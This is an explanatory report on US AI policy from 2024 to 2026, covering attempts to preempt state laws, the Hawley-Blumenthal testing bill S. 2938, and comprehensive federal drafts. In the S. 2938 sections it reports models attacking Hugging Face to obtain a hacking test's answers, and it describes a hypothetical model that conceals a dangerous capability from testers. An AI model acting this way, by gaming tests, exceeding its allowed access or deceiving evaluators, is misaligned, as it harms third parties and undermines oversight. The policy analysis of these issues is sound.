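Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that the report arrived as Republicans prepared to take control of both Congress and the White House. Obernolte therefore had a better chance than Schumer had had of seeing his party act on his proposals. By December 2026 the results were modest:

| Recommendation | What followed |
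|---|---|
| Give victims of harmful synthetic content the tools they need | The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025 |
| Widen access to the resources needed for AI research and training | Obernolte and the Democrat Don Beyer introduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025 |
| Expand AI training at the Defense Department | The defense act for fiscal 2026 added AI to the department's yearly cybersecurity training |
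| Teach AI skills in schools | President Trump issued an executive order on AI education in April 2025 |
| Involve humans in highly consequential decisions | A White House memo of April 2025 required human oversight of "high-impact" AI, but only in federal agencies |
| Help financial firms adopt AI responsibly | French Hill, a task force member who now chaired the Financial Services Committee, introduced a bill in July 2025 to let firms test AI products under regulators' supervision |
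| Study the federal and state rules that already apply to AI | The House voted in May 2025 for a ten-year pause on state AI laws |

The table lists what happened after the report, but the report did not cause all of it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the clearest success, and sexual deepfakes were one of the two priorities that Obernolte gave Bloomberg Government for the new Congress. But senators had introduced the bill in June 2024, and the Senate had passed it two weeks before the task force published its report. The House did not vote on it that year, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it in January 2025. The report may have helped the bill pass the House 409–2 that April, though the bill was so popular that it probably needed little help.

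Obernolte's other priority was access to AI resources for academics and entrepreneurs. The CREATE AI Act would give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers computing power, data and software they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot version since January 2024. Although the bill has sponsors from both parties and imposes no regulation, it was not among the enacted laws on Steptoe's August 2026 list.

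Most of the progress came through the executive branch or the defense act, neither of which required the Senate to pass a separate AI bill. Executive action also has limits. Under the April 2025 memo, agencies must test high-impact systems before using them and give people a way to appeal, but the memo doesn't bind private employers or banks, and a later administration can replace it.

The House moved furthest from the report on preemption. Five months after the task force recommended a study, Obernolte voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium and defended the idea in committee. He argued that Congress needed time to write a national framework before 50 states wrote their own. That argument may be right, but the task force had considered the same problem and had not agreed to preempt anything or suggested removing state rules before Congress had a federal one to replace them.

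Obernolte's 2026 proposals also depart from the sectoral principle. Both the Great American AI Act and the later FRONTIER Act put duties on developers based on what their models can do, regardless of the sector that uses them. The Great American AI Act's broad scope is hard to reconcile with the advice to legislate incrementally. The FRONTIER Act follows that advice much more closely because it is limited to basic duties for the largest developers.

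New state laws probably explain part of the change. No state had a frontier AI law in December 2024, but three did by July 2026. Members of Congress who wanted a single national rule for frontier models could no longer leave the subject to sectoral regulators, because none of those regulators had a rule that could replace the states' laws.

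## Attempts to block state AI laws in 2025 and 2026

Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI before Congress had written any federal duties for AI developers. They put a moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill and, when that failed, tried to add one to the annual defense act. After that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order that used lawsuits and federal grants against state laws, and his advisers sent Congress a plan to preempt them.

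### The moratorium in the House budget bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the budget bill in May 2025 and marked it up two days later. One section would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) warned that the ban might break Senate rules.

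The term "automated decision systems" made the ban very broad. It included software that uses statistics to produce a score or recommendation that materially influences a human decision, so the ban would have covered a simple program for ranking job applicants. States could still have passed laws on such software, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) pointed out that they were unlikely to pass laws they couldn't enforce.

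Before the floor vote, House Republicans limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The interstate commerce wording probably made little difference, since most commercial AI products cross state lines. The criminal exemption mattered more because it would have preserved laws that make sexual deepfakes a crime. The bill also exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treat AI the same as other systems that do the same job.

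A job applicant rejected because of race could therefore still have sued under a state's ordinary discrimination law, but Colorado could not have enforced the special duties in SB24-205. California, New York and Illinois had not yet enacted their frontier laws, and they could not have enforced them until 2035.

The House passed the budget bill 215–214 on May 22. The vote was hardly about AI, since the moratorium took up about 450 words, by PolitiFact's count (Tuquero, 2025), in a tax and spending bill of more than 1,000 pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known about the section and would have voted no had she known, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

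### Broadband money and the 99–1 vote

The ban was vulnerable under the Senate's Byrd rule because telling states not to enforce their laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget. The House had put the ban next to a $500 million appropriation for modernizing federal computer systems, according to the bill text in *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, but the appropriation did not depend on what any state did.

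Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in his text of June 5. Congress created the program in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it. The bill would add $500 million to the program, and a state that wanted a share would have to pause its AI laws for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, accepted this version on June 21.

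If the states had shared the new money evenly, each would have received about $10 million, which California or New York could easily have refused. But opponents argued that the wording could endanger a state's share of the program's original $42 billion. Cruz denied this. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans disliked the threat to popular internet grants, and that some thought their states already had valuable AI laws.

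One of those was a 2024 Tennessee law that protected musicians' voices from AI imitation. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz over the last weekend of June. They cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. The exemption applied only if a law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have claimed that almost any law forcing it to change a product imposed such a burden.

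Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday, June 30. In a statement to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, she said the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy before blocking state laws. That evening she joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

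The Senate adopted the amendment to strike the moratorium 99–1 early on July 1, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove it. With the Democrats united, four Republican votes were enough to strike the provision, and once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, its remaining supporters had little reason to vote publicly for a measure that would lose. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Trump signed it on July 4.

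The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a prominent Democrat who had signed his own state's AI law with reservations, also backed it. The privacy group EPIC counted 40 state attorneys general from both parties, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public interest organizations among the moratorium's opponents.

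Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, also asked congressional leaders to drop the provision. Republican leaders in Washington were thinking mainly about growth and competition with China, but the governors were concerned that the ban would take power from the states and stop them from enforcing laws that some of these governors had signed. Many conservatives also distrusted the companies that stood to benefit, as Blackburn's statement showed.

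### The defense bill

House leaders tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering adding preemption to the defense authorization act, and Trump called on Congress to put a single federal standard in that act or pass it separately.

Using the defense bill avoided the Byrd rule but still required Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats would not accept preemption without federal protections. Republicans were still divided, and Sanders and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida publicly opposed the plan. Adding a disputed measure to a must-pass bill also puts that bill at risk, so the negotiators had good reason to keep AI out of it. Scalise conceded in early December that leaders would have to look for another bill. The final defense act had no general preemption of state AI laws, and neither chamber voted on the idea.

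### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11. In it, he complained that states were creating 50 different sets of rules, forcing companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and regulating beyond their borders.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, and the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that might unconstitutionally compel disclosures. The second category could cover the three frontier laws, because publishing a safety plan is a form of disclosure.

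States on the list were to lose BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider whether they could require states not to enforce their AI laws while receiving grants. Cruz had offered much the same trade, but this version lacked congressional approval and involved far more money. About $21 billion remained in the program after the first round of plans.

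The order also gave tasks to two independent agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law about model outputs. After Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models. If adopted, the standard would at least replace some state rules with a federal one, but it is doubtful that the FCC, which regulates communications networks, has authority over AI developers.

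Both the lawsuits and the funding conditions rest on uncertain law. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expected the task force to argue that some state laws violate the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms it affected were in other states. A state law is therefore not invalid merely because companies elsewhere have to change what they do. The funding conditions are open to challenge because Congress has to state the conditions on a grant clearly, and the 2021 broadband law did not tell states to give up their AI laws.

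### The White House recommendation

Trump also told his advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress. In it, they could not propose preempting state AI laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or how a state buys and uses AI. These exceptions applied only to the recommendation and did not stop the task force from suing over the same kinds of law.

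The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026, recommends that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". It proposes barring states from regulating AI development, from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, and from penalizing a developer for what someone else unlawfully did with its model.

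States would keep their general laws, including those against fraud and for the protection of children and consumers. They would also keep control over zoning for data centers and over their own use of AI. The framework is more selective than the House moratorium was, although its wording leaves some cases unclear:

| State law | House moratorium, May 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
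| Frontier developers must publish a safety plan | Blocked | Blocked, if it counts as regulating AI development |
| Employers must assess hiring software for bias | Blocked | Probably blocked, if the burden is "undue" |
| No employer may discriminate by race | Kept | Kept |
| Chatbots must have safeguards for children, enforced by civil fines | Blocked | Unclear |
| State agencies must test AI before using it | Probably blocked | Kept |

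It is unclear whether the framework would protect the chatbot law, because its exemption is narrower than the one in Trump's order. The order exempted "child safety protections" in state AI laws, but the framework protects "generally applicable" laws, which may not include a law written for chatbots.

Unlike the moratorium, the framework would create some federal duties. AI services likely to attract children would have to check ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For frontier models, it recommends only that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand the models and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. It would not require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits, and it recommends against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Congress could follow the framework completely and leave frontier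 developers with fewer legal duties than they have now.

The framework is not binding. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, described it as a list of recommendations to Congress with no directives for the executive branch.

### Lawsuits and funding decisions since the order

The Justice Department first used its new policy against Colorado. xAI sued over the state's SB24-205 on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on April 24. It based its argument on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on interstate commerce. It objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the federal government's first attempt to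 invalidate a state AI law since the order.

No court decided whether the government was right. Colorado's attorney general and xAI agreed to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27, according to LawFuel, a legal news site. The legislature then replaced the law by votes of 57–6 and 34–1, and Polis signed the new version on May 14. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes a move from substantive duties about discrimination to a narrower system based on transparency, and attributes the change to complaints from both industry and the federal government. The order seems to have contributed to this retreat, but Colorado's lawmakers had doubts about their law well before Trump signed the order, and had already postponed the law once.

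In August the department also supported xAI against Minnesota, which had banned technology that turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images ("nudification"). Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it argue a point without joining the case. Minnesota's ban is a more awkward target than Colorado's law because Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual deepfakes.

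The FTC missed its March deadline and published only a proposed statement on July 1, with comments open until the end of July. Its announcement used Colorado's AI Act as the example of a law that federal law could override, although Colorado had replaced that act in May.

The Commerce Department was also late with its list, which had still not appeared in the spring, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026). The broadband guidance, also due on March 11, was repeatedly delayed. At a House hearing in June, Arielle Roth, who runs the agency in charge of the program, promised it for "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On September 3 the agency offered some of the money for connecting more places but left other uses for later, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). States were still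 waiting on September 30, when Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported further pressure from senators.

The threat may still discourage states from passing AI laws, but it is awkward for Republicans to carry out. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, for example, wants the leftover money for farm technology. The delay also holds up money for states that have no AI laws anyone in Washington objects to.

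### The arguments for and against preemption

Supporters of a single national rule usually argue first that complying with many different rules is expensive. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending in states and localities. A company that sells hiring software nationwide might have to follow different definitions, notice requirements and deadlines in each state. This legal work is especially hard on start-ups, which need much the same advice as large companies but have less revenue to pay for it.

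This is a serious argument about laws on the uses of AI, but the number of bills is weak evidence for it. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* distinguished nearly 100 laws in force from nearly 1,000 pending bills, and most bills never pass. Neither the executive order nor the White House framework estimates the cost of compliance. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because the three state laws on them are very similar and mostly don't apply to small companies.

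A second argument is that AI development inherently crosses state lines. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so one large state's rules may shape the product everywhere, including for people who never voted for them. The White House adds that AI development affects foreign policy and national security, which are federal responsibilities. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate frontier models itself, but it doesn't justify leaving them unregulated, because a model that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous whichever level of government is responsible for regulating it.

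Of the three arguments, competition with China is the most urgent for Trump, who said in the order that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win the race. Regulation could slow a company down if it required permission before each release, but the three frontier laws mostly require documents and reports. Trump also said in the order that his policies had already led to "trillions of dollars" of investment in AI. That investment came while the states were passing their laws.

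Opponents mostly object that preemption would remove state protections without replacing them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said the moratorium was meant to cancel state efforts against harms that were already spreading. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles as examples of what states can regulate. Congress has done little on AI and privacy, which supports the objection.

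Some opponents overstated how much legal protection would be lost, since fraud and discrimination would have remained illegal under both the House moratorium and the White House framework. But their objection is largely correct for frontier models, because no general law requires a developer to publish a safety plan or report that it has lost control of a model.

Companies that already have relief from state laws also have less reason to accept federal duties in exchange for it. Obernolte had defended the moratorium as a way to give Congress time, but House members drafted federal duties for frontier developers without one, after states had begun to pass their own laws. This suggests that Congress did not need a pause, though it doesn't prove that a pause would have stopped Congress from acting.

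Many state officials who oppose a moratorium also want a federal law. On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

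## The Hawley-Blumenthal plan for federal testing before release

While Republican leaders were trying to remove state AI rules, Republican Senator Josh Hawley was working with Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal on strict federal ones. They published a broad plan in 2023 and introduced a much narrower bill on the largest models in 2025. The bill would cover about as few companies as a narrow accountability bill but require far more of them. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing program before releasing a model, and hand over even the model's weights if the government asked.

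### The 2023 framework

Hawley and Blumenthal announced their framework on September 8, 2023, five days before Schumer's first forum. Blumenthal called it the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

The framework's main proposal was a licensing requirement. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before deployment, control its data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement.

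The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. To make this easier, Congress would state that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Section 230 is a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. If someone posts a lie about you on a social network, you can sue that person but usually not the network. It is less clear whether the law protects an AI company when its chatbot makes up the lie, because no other user wrote it. That June, Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to remove the protection for generative AI, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office.

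The rest of the framework covered export controls, labels on deepfakes, a right to human review of adverse decisions, and limits on generative AI for children. Anna Lenhart, a researcher at the University of Maryland, welcomed the framework in WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), but doubted that one body could have the expertise to oversee AI in fields as different as self-driving cars, health care and housing. A year later, the House task force preferred sectoral regulators for a similar reason.

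Blumenthal defended the plan at a hearing the following week. He said nobody thinks general laws on competition or drug safety make rules on cars and medical devices unnecessary, according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from his office. This is a good argument for AI rules, but it doesn't address Lenhart's doubt about putting a single agency in charge of them.

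Blumenthal hoped to have a bill by the end of 2023. Instead, the senators later pursued parts of the framework separately. In September 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, explains that the act would treat AI systems as products so that people could sue when the systems harm them. The testing proposal went into a different bill.

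### What S. 2938 requires

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed California's SB 53. It would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but only Congress could put it into effect.

The bill has no revenue threshold. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A start-up that substantially modified an open model above the bill's compute threshold would therefore have the same duties as the company that trained it.

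The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide the system's code, training data, weights and interface, and details of its training and architecture. Nobody could release, sell or give outsiders access to a covered system, including by making it open source, without meeting these duties. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

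The program would test for "adverse AI incidents", including weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (a system deceiving the people who run it), loss of control, and significant damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. Some of these definitions are very broad. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case where a system disobeys its operator, such as a customer service chatbot discussing refunds after being told not to. This breadth does little harm in a testing program, but it would cause problems if a later law attached penalties to the definition.

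The bill resembles S. 5616, which Romney's group had introduced nine months earlier, but the government's role is different:

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | The developer, using the government's evaluation | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Dangers covered | Biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and jobs |
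| Power to prohibit a release because of the results | Yes | None stated |
| Time limit | Review of up to 90 days | None |
| Fine | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |

The testing is also supposed to help Congress write a permanent law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for federal oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification, licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware. If the department took the full 90 days to start the program, it would have about nine months of test results to base the plan on. The department would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

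The department would also have to develop options for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The department could only propose nationalization, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out.

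S. 2938 has no preemption clause, so the three state frontier laws would continue to apply.

### One model's path to release

Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1, using 3 × 10^26 operations, and plans to start selling it on May 1. The bill has covered the company since it took steps to begin the training run. But the company has to provide materials only when the department asks for them, and the bill does not require the company to announce that the model exists.

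The department hears about the model and asks for the weights, code and training data, which the company provides on March 10. The company's own engineers can already use the model freely, because the ban on deployment applies only to access outside the company.

The department's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, then tries to get around the model's safeguards. It finds that the model will help an attacker break into an electric utility's network, which is a threat to critical infrastructure, and that the model hides this ability when testers ask about it, which is scheming. The department gives the company a formal report with recommended safeguards.

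The company can now ignore the report and start selling the model on May 1. It has taken part in the program and provided what the department asked for, and the bill doesn't require a passing result. The bill contains no safety criteria, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a ban on deployment until a model meets them. The findings would still help the department write its plan for Congress.

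The outcome is less clear if the department is still testing on May 1. The company could argue that it has done everything the law requires. The department could reply that taking part means waiting for the tests to finish, or it could ask for more data. The bill sets no deadline and no procedure for appeals, and a company that guessed wrong would pay at least $1 million a day, so most companies would probably wait.

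If the company instead refused to give up the weights, it would owe the fine even before releasing anything. A year of refusal would cost at least $365 million. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the penalty is high enough to hurt even the largest companies. The bill sets no maximum, but if courts imposed only the minimum, that effect would be less certain, because a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would lose less than 1 percent of that revenue.

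### The case for and against mandatory testing

The main argument for government testing is that companies have a commercial reason to find their own models safe. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office, quotes Blumenthal as saying that companies had "rushed to market" with products that often lacked basic testing. Under the state laws, the company assesses its own model's risks, and even the Illinois audit checks only whether the company complied with the law. S. 2938 would have someone outside the company examine the model itself. Testers with security clearances could also check for dangers, such as help with nuclear weapons, that most companies lack the classified knowledge to judge.

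Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* as a serious attempt at transparency and accountability. A writer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also supported it in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), partly because it takes superintelligence seriously, but regretted that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The Energy Department could, however, request materials from a company that had started training, if it knew about the model.

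The most common objection is delay. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Reason added that compliance would use up time and money that companies need to keep America's lead in AI. Ball's description overstates the bill, which gives the department no power to reject a model. His warning is still fair in practice, because the department could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more information. Congress could largely prevent such delays with a deadline like the one in S. 5616.

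Patrick Coyle, who writes about security legislation, pointed out in *Review* (2025) that nothing in the bill limits the department's sharing of what it receives, whether by choice or under the Freedom of Information Act. That act already exempts trade secrets and classified material, so a public request is unlikely to expose a model's weights. Theft is a bigger worry, because every extra copy of the weights gives a foreign intelligence service another target, and the bill sets no security standard for the government's copy. The bill does classify much of the testing, however, and the department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets.

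Coyle also noted that the bill provides no new money, whereas S. 5616 authorized funding for its office. The Energy Department is a reasonable choice because it has some of the world's fastest supercomputers and does a lot of national security research. But within three months it would have to open the program and find people who know how to test frontier models. A badly staffed program would make the delay worse.

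A large company can cover the legal and technical costs of compliance with revenue from customers, but a university or nonprofit that gives away an open model has no such income. The bill makes no exception for them. An exception would be hard to justify on safety grounds, though, because an open release cannot be undone, which makes testing beforehand more valuable.

Even good tests would miss some dangers. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, has argued that testing before release is important but insufficient, and that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterward. S. 2938 doesn't require such reports, but the state laws do. Combining the two approaches would be stronger than using either alone.

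Hawley and Blumenthal have answered these objections mostly in general terms. Hawley told Roll Call, in *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), that "the status quo is not acceptable" because AI corporations could do whatever they wanted at the expense of workers and the public. The bill's stated purpose, to give Congress evidence from actual tests before it chooses permanent rules, is a better answer to people who think it is too early to regulate.

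### The letter of September 2026

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz, who wanted light regulation. Blackburn, a member of the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, although the industry's opposition could still stop it.

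The bill got more attention after AI agents began breaking into other organizations' systems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. In September, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned that AI could threaten human existence.

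Hawley and Blumenthal then wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote. They argued that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what these agents could do to computer networks, and that industry-led evaluations "are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The incidents support their general point, but S. 2938 might not have prevented the best-known one. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and the bill's ban on deployment doesn't apply until a developer gives outsiders access. The department might have found the danger earlier if it had already asked for the models, but the bill wouldn't have required OpenAI to wait for a federal evaluation before running its own tests.

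In a September 16 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked senators to require independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. The coalition also wanted the government to set binding safety standards, which S. 2938 leaves for later.

Hawley presented his bill more modestly, telling Roll Call in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". Other senators also had reason to want more process. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), released by Senator Adam Schiff's office in August, had asked the administration what process and standards it used to decide when a model was dangerous enough to restrict.

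Congressional leaders did not schedule a vote before the election. On September 30, Hawley held a subcommittee hearing on rogue agents, where Blumenthal again asked for support for S. 2938. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans stressed competition with China.

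Hawley had by then returned to the liability part of the 2023 framework. The day before the hearing, he announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to companies and users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

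## Two comprehensive drafts of 2026

Two Republicans each released a draft of a comprehensive AI statute in 2026. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released hers in March. Jay Obernolte, who had supported it, released his in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both drafts would replace some state rules with federal ones, but they would regulate quite different things.

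### Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Marsha Blackburn's office published her first outline in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), eight days after Trump signed his order on state AI laws. She released the full text on March 18, 2026. It is 291 pages long, according to Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026).

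*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Marsha Blackburn's office, sorts the draft's protections under "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. The broadest rule, a duty of care, would require AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and private individuals could sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. A company that deployed someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused that system. The draft would phase out Section 230 altogether, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal only wanted to stop AI companies from relying on it.

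Much of the rest comes from older bills. The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to protect users under 17, and the NO FAKES Act would make people liable for distributing a digital copy of someone's voice or likeness without permission. AI Law Wiki's *News TRUMP AMERICA AI Act 2026* (2026) also lists fines of up to $100,000 per offense for chatbots that solicit minors to engage in sexual conduct, suicide or violence.

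The copyright section would be the hardest on AI companies. Developers often defend training on books and articles without permission as "fair use", an exception in copyright law. The draft would exclude such training from fair use and let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a company had trained on their work.

To protect conservatives, the draft would require outside audits for discrimination based on political affiliation. To protect communities, it would require certain companies to report AI-related job losses every quarter. It would also create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department, with the same name and purpose as the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938. The program is the only item in her office's summary that deals directly with catastrophic risk.

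MeriTalk reported that the draft would preempt state laws. Blackburn promised "one federal rulebook", but her office's summary did not list which state laws the draft would preempt.

Blackburn named her draft after Trump and presented it as a way to write his order into law, but it would regulate companies far more heavily than he had proposed. Two days later, the White House published its own framework, which Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) described as "light-touch". The law firm called Blackburn's draft the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed. An AI company would probably rather comply with all three state frontier laws than with her draft, which would expose it to private lawsuits under a general duty of care and remove its fair use defense.

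In April, Marsha Blackburn's office announced support for her bill, then still a discussion draft, from conservative leaders and advocates for creators and children's online safety (*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) noted that Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee and had clashed with Ted Cruz over state AI laws. Cruz's committee would handle much of the draft, so it faced a difficult path even among Republicans.

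### The four titles of the Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page draft on June 4, 2026, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Trahan wrote that she came to support a bill because of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, which Anthropic had announced in April.

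Obernolte's position as chair of the House Republican Policy Committee gave the draft some weight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But neither sponsor had a leadership role on the Energy and Commerce Committee, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out, so neither could schedule a markup there.

Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes four titles:

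| Title | Main contents |
|---|---|
| I. Frontier AI governance | Duties for frontier developers, CAISI, preemption, penalties for AI-assisted fraud, a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech |
| II. Workforce | AI education, data and forecasts on jobs, disclosure of layoffs caused by AI |
| III. Cybersecurity | Renewal until 2035 of a law that lets companies share information about threats, grants for people who maintain critical open-source software |
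| IV. Research, development and international cooperation | Testing facilities, prize competitions, the National AI Research Resource, alliances on technical standards |

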